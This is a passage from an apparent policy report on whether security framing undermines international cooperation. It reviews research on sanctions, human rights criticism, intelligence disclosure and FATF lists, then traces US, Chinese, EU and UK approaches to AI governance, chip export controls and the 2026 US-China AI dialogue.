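In the 1990s, the main data on sanctions were 116 cases collected by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. By their strictest definition, more than 35% of the cases were successes, and fewer than 30% were complete failures. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) reports that statistical tests strongly supported his model.

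His book also compares American pressure on the South and North Korean nuclear programmes. In the mid-1970s, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. North Korea held out for years, and in 1994 it agreed to a freeze only in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. Both governments saw the bomb as a matter of survival, yet South Korea gave in, so a security issue does not by itself make economic pressure useless. But South Korea also relied on American troops for its defence, so it had much more than trade to lose.

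The data on sanctions have serious problems. Robert Pape argued in 1997 that only 5 of the 40 successes claimed for sanctions were real, partly because military force had settled many of the disputes. Selection effects also distort the data. If a target gives in to a threat, the sender never imposes the sanctions, so a list of imposed sanctions omits a case in which the threat worked.

Selection also affects the comparison between allies and rivals. As the table shows, Drezner expects a government to threaten an ally with sanctions only if they would hurt the ally much more than its own country. The recorded cases involving allies are therefore mostly ones in which the sender had a strong advantage. Drezner's tests account for the difference in costs, which helps, but they cannot include disputes in which a government decided not to threaten its ally.

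Newer data solve part of the problem. In 2014, Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi published a database of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that governments never carried out. But no database can include the violations that governments decided against because they feared a penalty.

If Drezner is right, governments are more willing to use economic pressure against rivals, where it is often ineffective, than against allies, where it works better.

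### Criticism from friends and rivals

Criticism seems to follow a similar pattern. The best evidence comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine each other's human rights records. Every few years, each government reports on its own record and other governments recommend improvements. The government under review must then say publicly which recommendations it accepts.

The political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten analysed 41,066 of these recommendations, which covered 192 countries in the first round of reviews and 112 in the second. They rated how demanding each one was on a three-point scale. Governments accepted 96% of the mildest recommendations, which offered praise or asked for very little, 84% of the middle group, and 56% of those that asked for a specific change in behaviour.

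Terman and Voeten then asked whether it mattered who made the recommendation. They compared recommendations of equal severity on the same kind of issue, and allowed for each country's general tendency to criticise others or accept criticism. Their main measure of friendship between two governments was how similarly the two voted in the UN General Assembly.

Friendly governments criticised each other more gently. During Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 countries that spoke used their time to congratulate it. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy, and France avoided the subject of torture.

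But when friends did criticise, governments listened more. If the critic's voting record was closer to the government's own by one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries), the chance that the government accepted a recommendation rose by six percentage points, and by eight for the most demanding recommendations. Governments were also more receptive to countries that sold them weapons. A formal military alliance made no clear difference once the analysis took voting into account, and the results for aid donors were mixed. The friends that governments listened to more were therefore mostly like-minded governments and arms suppliers.

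Terman and Voeten explain the pattern by what the critic risks. Governments expect criticism from rivals and can dismiss it as malice. A friendly government endangers a valuable relationship by speaking up, which suggests that it cares about the issue and may act on it.

Accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act, though. UPR Info, the non-profit organisation that compiled the data, found that after two and a half years governments had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they accepted, compared with 19% of those they did not. Some of that difference must come from governments accepting what they already planned to do. Friendly states may also choose demands they know a government is ready to meet. The severity ratings could easily miss this because they relied largely on the first verb of each recommendation.

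Terman's 2023 book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* adds survey experiments, case studies and data from many countries. In an interview with UChicago News, she said that foreign criticism tends to make people more nationalistic and more hostile to human rights advocacy, so leaders can gain support at home by defying the criticism. She also said her theory implies that governments criticise most where it is least likely to help, because criticising a rival is easy and often popular.

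Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons of countries do, because experimenters can randomly assign what each participant reads. But these experiments measure the opinions of ordinary people, who may have little say over a secret weapons programme.

Findings about human rights may not apply to weapons or AI. A government that tortures prisoners mainly harms its own people, and it does not fall behind a rival by stopping. Carnegie and Carson observe in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that human rights violations often pose little threat to other states, unlike breaches of arms control agreements.

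Torture victims can also describe what happened to them, while a hidden laboratory or a computer running a banned experiment may leave outsiders with almost nothing to report. The states that most need to restrain each other in an arms race are usually rivals, and Terman and Voeten would expect criticism from rivals to count for least. If the United States accused China of breaking an AI agreement, or vice versa, the accused government could tell its public that a competitor was trying to hold the country back. Criticism from its partners might be harder to dismiss, if they were willing to offer it.

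### Evidence that states keep to themselves

Before anyone can criticise a violation, someone has to reveal it. The American political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have studied why governments with evidence of wrongdoing often stay silent. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* describes a "disclosure dilemma". By releasing information, a government can expose a violator and rally others against it, but it may also reveal how it got the information. The people it was watching can then stop using a tapped telephone line or move equipment out of a satellite's view, and a human source may go to prison or die.

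During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and won support at home and abroad. In March 1963, the head of the CIA wrote that these disclosures had damaged US ability to collect intelligence. In 1978, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They recognised that publicity would help other countries act against Pakistan, but they withheld what they knew.

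Governments withhold commercial information for similar reasons. After Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry, Canada withheld many documents that might have helped to clear it. Documents in trade disputes can reveal production costs or customer lists to competitors. So states can withhold evidence even when nobody has framed the dispute as a security matter.

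Carnegie and Carson's solution is for an international organisation to receive the information and keep it secret. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) tests this on the IAEA, using new data on the intelligence that states gave the agency and a review of every case of nuclear proliferation. After the agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

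Better protection plausibly leads to more sharing, because safer handling removes a specific reason to withhold information. The fall in suspected facilities could have other causes. The agency also gained wider inspection powers after the 1991 Gulf War exposed how far Iraq's secret programme had advanced, and the end of the Cold War made it easier for governments to unite against a violator.

Secrecy also creates new problems. States can influence whom the agency investigates by choosing which violations to report. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes former agency officials Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who wrote that the agency had no transparent process for authenticating intelligence. An accused state can more easily call the accusation a fabrication if it cannot see the evidence.

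Confidential sharing helps inspections more than it helps public criticism. An inspector can use a secret tip to decide where to look, but a government that wants to shame a violator still needs evidence it can publish.

### When exposure spreads violations

Sometimes a government has a reason to hide another state's violation even if revealing it would not endanger any source. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken a regime in two ways. In the pessimism mechanism, states learn that cheating is common and may conclude that it does little harm to a country's reputation. In the threat mechanism, a state learns that a neighbour or enemy is arming and breaks the rules to defend itself.

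Their model has a state that enforces the rules, a violator and a third state that does not know about the violation. The enforcer can expose the violator and threaten to punish it, which works if the violator backs down. The enforcer does better to keep quiet only when the violator won't back down and the third state would respond by breaking the rules too.

Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with American policy towards 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1960s. They used declassified documents to judge what American officials expected at the time.

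| What US officials expected | Violator likely to give in | Violator unlikely to give in |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Algeria, Libya: disclosed | Argentina, Brazil: disclosed |
| High risk that others would follow | Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan: disclosed | India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa: concealed |

Israel is the clearest example. By 1969, the US government had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Officials feared that Arab states would seek their own bombs or Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries elsewhere would refuse to join the new NPT. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would keep its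 weapons secret.

All 13 cases fit the prediction, but "disclosed" includes sharing information privately with other governments, so not all of these cases involved public exposure. Carnegie and Carson use Pakistan as an example both of protecting intelligence sources and of preventing further violations, which suggests the two motives are hard to separate. They also acknowledge that other factors could explain the silence about Pakistan. The United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan in the 1980s.

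Terman's research suggests that the United States may instead have been protecting its friends. This could explain the case of Israel, but not why American officials disclosed what they knew about South Korea and Taiwan, which were also close partners.

A larger limitation is that the documents record officials' fears, which may have been exaggerated. In 1970, the New York Times reported that the US government believed Israel had the bomb or its parts, and that officials were especially worried about the effect on India, Japan and Sweden. Japan and Sweden joined the NPT anyway. India never joined and tested a nuclear device in 1974, but it had its own reasons, including a rivalry with China, which already had the bomb. The leak is only a partial test of those fears, because Israel never confirmed the story.

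Concealment can also do damage in the long run. If states know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them, and they may arm against programmes that do not exist. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation is less likely to hide violations for strategic reasons, because many states take part in its work.

This research complicates the advice of Chayes and Chayes, who regard openness as one of the main remedies for noncompliance. Publicity is likely to help if someone can persuade the violator to stop, but it may leave the regime worse off if nobody can and others are ready to follow the violator's example.

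### Lists of countries that fail to stop terrorist financing

Terrorist financing is a good test of whether reputational tools can work on a security matter. Governments treat it as a serious threat but police it largely by publishing lists of countries with weak rules against it.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes these lists. A group of governments founded it in 1989 to combat drug money, and it later began to combat terrorist financing as well. Its recommendations are not legally binding. About every ten years, a team of experts reviews a country's laws, visits the country and drafts a report. FATF's members discuss the report before deciding whether to list the country.

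The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts a country on its grey list, and monitors it more closely, if the country has serious gaps in its controls on money laundering and terrorist financing but has promised to fix them. In early 2023, the list had 24 entries, including Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye. FATF can also ask governments to make their banks restrict dealings with a country, but it has done so only against Iran and North Korea.

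Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that markets turn these lists into an economic penalty. International banks read a listing as a warning and move money elsewhere. According to UCLA's summary of her later book, the listed country's own banks then press their government for new laws. She finds that the lists greatly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime.

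Other researchers disagree about how much a listing hurts. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a review by the law firm White & Case, collects several estimates. One analysis, covering 2010 to 2015, found that listing reduced cross-border bank liabilities (roughly, what foreign banks have at stake with a country) by about 16%. Another found that payments from abroad fell by up to 10%, while outgoing payments did not change. A third found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of national income. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) compared each listed country with a weighted average of similar ones and found that listing lowered income per person in a third of the countries studied.

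In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) doubt that markets enforce the lists at all. When they re-examined Morse's statistics on bank liabilities, they found that gaps in the data had reduced her main analysis from 47 countries to 10. With a larger sample, the estimated fall in liabilities shrank to 2 or 3%, too small to distinguish from chance. They still found no clear effect when they extended the data to 2020, used a newer statistical method and also looked at investment and development aid.

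However, their results do not rule out a sizeable effect. The newer method's best estimate is a fall of about 10% in bank liabilities, but the plausible range runs from a 35% fall to a 26% rise. Morse's estimate is well within that range, so the data are too weak to show who is right.

Interviews with people who help banks check their customers give a better reason for doubt. Banks consult dozens or even hundreds of lists, and many buy detailed information about individual clients, so a list that covers a whole country adds little. The standard 107-question questionnaire that a group of large international banks uses to assess other banks never mentions the FATF lists.

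Case-Ruchala and Nance accept that governments change their laws to stay off FATF's lists. They think governments do so because they believe a listing will hurt them, whether or not it does. If so, FATF can influence states with little effort, but it could lose that influence if enough governments stopped believing that a listing would hurt them.

New laws may also change little in practice, since banks sometimes ignore the rules. Some evidence suggests that FATF's work affects the economy in other ways. *No Country for Dirty Money* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025), which studied FATF's country evaluations instead of its lists, found that stronger rules reduced trade between countries by 4% on average but increased foreign direct investment by 8%.

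FATF shows that governments will accept public ratings on a subject they regard as a security threat, and will change their laws in response. But terrorist financing is unusually well suited to this approach. Most governments want to stop it anyway, and reviewers can read a country's banking laws without access to military sites. Many of the listed countries are small or medium-sized economies that depend on foreign banks and give up little of strategic value by complying.

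The lists have had much less effect on determined opponents such as Iran and North Korea, which have endured the harshest measures for years. FATF has also been more cautious with a major power. In February 2023, it suspended Russia's membership because of the war in Ukraine, but it did not put Russia on either list, although Ukraine had asked it to.

### Experiments on security framing

All the studies so far compare countries, disputes or critics. Researchers can test the effect of the security label itself by describing the same issue in different ways to randomly chosen groups of people and comparing their answers.

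In a study published in 2012, Teresa Myers, Matthew Nisbet and colleagues gave 1,127 Americans news articles that presented climate change as a problem for the environment, public health or national security. The health version was the most likely to make readers hopeful. The security version tended to anger people who already doubted that climate change was a problem, which suggests that a security frame can alienate the people it is meant to persuade. But the researchers measured emotions and did not ask about cooperation with other countries.

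Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe addressed the question more directly in a survey of 2,000 Americans in June 2018. They told everyone that analysts believed the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some people then read an article that urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, along with a quotation from either Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking. A control group read no article.

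Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. Those who wanted cooperation were almost as likely as others to want military investment.

The articles had little effect. The one with the Musk quotation reduced support for military investment by about a quarter, but none clearly changed support for cooperation. The call to stay ahead of China did not make people less willing to work with China, which is evidence against a simple view that threat framing turns the public against cooperation.

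The experiment is a weak test of security framing, though, because everyone had already read about an arms race, and no group read about AI as an ordinary commercial or scientific matter. It also took place more than four years before ChatGPT made AI a familiar subject. Participants gave their opinion of cooperation in general, without reading about any limits, inspections or penalties, so the experiment did not test support for an agreement.

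A better experiment would describe the same AI agreement to every participant and vary only the introduction, which would present AI either as a military contest or as an industry with safety problems. Participants could then be asked whether they would accept foreign inspectors, and whether they would still support the agreement if it meant their country lost part of its lead in AI. Including officials as well as the public would be especially useful, because officials decide what to share with a rival, usually in private.

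## How governments have framed AI and where they have negotiated it

Several scholars have counted the words in government strategies, orders and speeches about AI, which gives a rough record of how governments framed the technology. Summits, export rules and bilateral talks show how the same governments dealt with one another. If security framing drives issues out of cooperative forums, governments should negotiate less in those forums as they describe AI more in security terms. The two have been only loosely related.

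### Threat and risk in American texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 texts by US government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and news outlets. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

They found both threat framing and risk framing within one government. The clearest contrast was between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. The table gives each code's share of the coding in each document.

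| Code | Biden's order | Commission's report |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the two institutions' jobs, since a security commission's job is to look for adversaries. They also consider a political explanation, because most of the threat texts came from Trump's first term and most of the risk texts from Biden's. They leave that question open, partly because an order Trump issued in 2020 was closer to the risk pattern.

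Two of the 25 texts had no security framing. One was a 2024 State Department statement on AI, which named no enemy, no danger and nothing in need of protection. The researchers found their government documents by searching for ones that discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the 92% of texts with security framing is not an estimate for all American official writing on AI.

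The counts of paired codes also need adjusting, because "risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times, a ratio of more than nine to one, but the adjusted ratio is closer to three to one. "Militarization" appeared with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times, which leans slightly towards "threat" after the same adjustment. The pattern that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe still holds, but it is weaker than in the raw counts.

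A high count can also reflect a document's subject rather than its author's attitude. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of the coding in a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, and the researchers treat this as a sign of threat framing. But the service writes neutral briefings for members of Congress, and a briefing on military AI will mention the military often, whatever its author thinks.

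All 25 texts predate 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, so the study's best example of risk framing was no longer policy when the study came out.

The technical organisations mostly wrote about humanity rather than the nation. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, called for international governance. An exception was a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which described the United States as the leader of a free world under threat from China.

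Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think cooperation can sometimes survive national framing. A government that fears AI-designed germs will harm its own country may make developers limit what their models can do in biology, which also protects other countries. One that fears Chinese spies may make companies guard their models more closely, which also keeps the models away from criminals. They think the framing does the most harm when it is about beating a rival to the technology. This is plausible, but it is based on examples like these and the history of biological weapons, not on the word counts.

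### The same word in three jurisdictions

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. For each jurisdiction they built a network of terms, linking two terms if they tended to appear within 15 words of each other. Their measure of closeness is

NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −log p(x, y)

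Here p(x) is the share of 15-word stretches that contain term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 1 means the terms always appear together, and 0 means they appear together no more often than chance would predict.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | High-risk | Risk | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Terms closest to "safety" | Health, security, trustworthy AI | Robustness, reliability, risk mitigation | Stability, testing, rights and interests |
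| Terms at the centre of enforcement | Conformity assessment, notified bodies, quality management | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. The EU regulates AI as a product that inspectors can certify before sale, the United States manages it as a system whose performance engineers can improve, and China supervises it as a part of social order. The researchers argue that coordination fails because governments have no common object to regulate, not because they disagree about values. If so, all three could sign a statement on "AI safety" and agree on very little, even without security framing to divide them.

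Some of the differences are small. The published scores are consistent with networks of about 50 terms each. In an American network of that size, "risk" would have links to 19 other terms and "AI" to 18, so a single link would separate first place from second. In the Chinese results, *anquan* scores 0.242 with "stability" and 0.226 with "testing", so the scores are weak evidence that Chinese officials think of safety mainly as social order.

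The texts studied include the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, all of which deal largely with civilian AI. No foreign rival appears among the leading terms in any of the three networks, which suggests that threat framing had not taken over the main civilian rules. A collection of chip controls and military strategies would probably produce very different results.

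### What word counts cannot show

Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, argued in 2021 that China's central government was framing AI as a security issue to mobilise local officials, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technology and competition with other powers made these groups receptive. Zeng also warned that the approach could damage China's own goals for AI. In 2023 the political economist Daniel Mügge examined how security arguments were entering the EU's digital regulation, which officials had built mainly around the single market.

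If Chinese security language is meant to get provincial governments to spend money, as Zeng argues, a count of it would be weak evidence of what Beijing would accept from a foreign negotiator.

A count cannot show whether an audience accepted a securitizing move, or whether officials chose a policy first and the words afterwards. It also misses the routine security work that the Paris School studies. The vocabulary can change too. By September 2026, the Trump administration preferred the term "super intelligence", or SI, so a search of White House documents for "artificial intelligence" would return fewer results even though the subject had not changed.

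### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the EU. They warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to work together on identifying the risks. They framed these as risks to humanity as a whole, and no signatory withdrew.

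But China took part in only some of the work. The British government had reserved part of the programme for like-minded countries, and on the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release. Here China's partners moved the most sensitive subject to a narrower forum. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. This was a refusal, the first form of withdrawal, though the statement was not binding.

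At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for almost opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and warned other governments against putting more pressure on American technology companies.

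Britain declined to sign because the text had too little about security in it. The simple theory would instead predict a refusal meant to keep security out of a common forum. The United States objected mostly on grounds of regulation and commercial freedom, although Vance also warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments. A coder who recorded only that neither country signed would miss this difference.

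Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the centre's new duties included testing for cyber and biological dangers and assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries.

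The two renamings are a useful test because the organisations and much of their technical work continued under the new labels. Both institutes stayed in the international network of such bodies after they were renamed. The network had first met in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. But the change narrowed what the institutes could discuss with others, since they now gave less attention to social harms that many other countries cared about. The American case also shows that officials can reject security language as an excuse for regulation while giving an agency more security work.

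The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, partly reversed the refusals in Paris. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration was voluntary and focused heavily on economic growth and access to AI. Downs and colleagues could easily explain the reversal, because a government can sign a shallow agreement without giving anything up. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the same event that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

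Governments have held separate summits on military AI since 2023, at first organised by the Netherlands and South Korea. Both the United States and China supported the first joint text, in The Hague. China did not support the second, in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and neither the United States nor China did. This is the clearest decline in the record on AI, but a shift to security framing can't explain it, because military AI had always been a security matter.

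### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies on AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise evidence but do not recommend policies. The other is a yearly dialogue among governments, first due to meet in Geneva in July 2026. Both cover only non-military AI. This is the second form of withdrawal, since governments exempted security matters before the work began, as they had in the AI laws of the EU and the Council of Europe.

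American opposition then became open. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach. The United States was rejecting the regime, but its stated reason was again control by the UN, and a panel that writes non-binding summaries poses little obvious danger to American security.

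China took the opposite position and made the UN central to its diplomacy. It also set up its own organisation for international cooperation on AI. Shifting substantive work there would mean changing forums, but so far China has presented the organisation as an addition to the UN process. Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

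### American chip controls

Governments have taken much stronger measures over AI hardware than over AI itself. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that in certain technologies the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", an unusually plain official statement of concern about relative gains. Three weeks later, the administration restricted sales to China of the chips used to train large AI models.

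| Date | What the US government did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Changed the technical limits to catch chips that Nvidia, the leading maker, had redesigned to stay below them | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Announced a worldwide licensing system for chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training) | Tighter |
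| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Dropped the worldwide system just before companies had to comply | Looser |
| August 2025 | Began to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200, with a 25% share for the government | Looser |
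| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad | Tighter |

The United States adopted the first of these controls alone, outside the consensus of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of some of their own chipmaking equipment. This is the third form of withdrawal. But no international body had been deciding who could buy AI chips, so the controls did not take AI out of an existing cooperative regime.

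The loosening in 2025 is more informative about framing. AI chips had become more important since 2022, and Trump still spoke of a race that the United States had to win. Yet his administration allowed, in return for payment, exports that the government had blocked as a danger to national security. Trade negotiations with China, Nvidia's lobbying and the hope of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips all contributed to the change. Governments can evidently relax a policy they have justified on security grounds, even when the stakes and the rival stay the same.

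The November 2026 rule closed a gap in the older ones, which had let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on chips they could not buy. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that data centres abroad that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia now have to identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licence requirements, because American officials see a higher risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. The rule followed suspicions that a Singapore-based company had diverted Nvidia chips to China. It is an interim final rule (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), like the 2024 exemption for standards work.

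### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but does not cover giving foreigners access to one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licences. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

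China's commerce ministry combined several framings. It said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse, a framing closer to risk than to threat. The timing, after four years of American chip controls, also suggests a framing of rivalry. The draft may also give Chinese negotiators something to trade, which would make it as much a commercial tool as a security one.

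The draft's exemptions protect the most common ways researchers share their work, and it is not a withdrawal from any AI forum. It could still make cooperation on testing harder, because a developer might need a licence before evaluators in another country could run a restricted Chinese model on their own computers ahead of its release. American companies had a similar problem in standards meetings after the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, and it took three exemptions to solve most of it.

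### A dialogue prepared by trade officials

Diplomats and security officials from the United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but they issued no joint statement and never held a second round of talks. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The next attempt came through a different part of each government. On 20 September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the trade talks with China, proposed that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI talks as part of consultations on the economy and trade.

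Xi was in Washington for a summit later that week. As it ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement and argued that the US and Chinese governments needed a habit of talking before a crisis came. Late that night, the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

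The two sides used different names for the subject. The White House said they had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Guo and Zhang's argument about shared words and different objects may apply unusually literally here, although a warning system needs much less common ground than a regulation.

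The agreement had no means of verification and no penalty for staying silent. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

Chinese commentators had noticed the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up concrete questions in November. It suggested that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if a government failed to report one. The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California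 state senator, who thought his state could build trust with China while the federal government moved more slowly.

Beijing treated the bilateral channel as an addition to wider forums. At a press conference on 28 September, a reporter suggested that the new arrangement reflected the narrow American approach and asked whether China was changing its position. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's spokesperson as replying that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

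### What the November meeting produced

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the dialogue, saying it would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

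Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. The main result for AI was a spoken commitment. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This commitment goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

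The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it did not mention an agreement on military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but Xinhua's account contains nothing of that kind. More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the military pledge would work.

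Neither side appears to have published reporting thresholds, a testing method or the results of a separate session of the dialogue. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in Caixin, had already proposed that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties would go further than an alert channel because they would apply all the time, not just after something had gone wrong.

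Bessent used both framings in one television interview. He presented human control of military AI as a shared interest unrelated to competition. He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Sears expected one framing to prevail within each great power. So far the Trump administration has kept both, applying the first to accidents and weapons and the second to chips and commercial models.

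That division may make the dialogue possible. A state risks little by warning another about an incident if the channel stays confidential, and a state that receives no warning is no worse off than before. The danger of betrayal is therefore small, as in the low-stakes version of the cooperation game. The weak point is that the dialogue relies on governments to be honest. A useful warning could reveal how capable a model is or how badly a laboratory guards it, and without verification a government can keep quiet and hope nobody finds out.

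### Whether AI left its forums

AI had international forums before the summits. The OECD adopted principles on AI in 2019, and the G20, which includes China, endorsed a version of them within weeks. ISO and IEC have had a joint committee on AI standards since 2017, with an American secretariat and both American and Chinese members. These bodies produce principles and voluntary standards, but they don't review what a government does with its most advanced models and can't impose penalties.

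Security fears arguably drove H5N1 samples out of the influenza network, but governments had never built an equivalent network for AI, so it is misleading to say that such fears drove AI out of cooperative regimes. The arrangements that governments left or refused after 2023 were mostly declarations and a UN panel with no power over them. Some of those refusals came from a dislike of regulation, which can extend to entirely civilian products.

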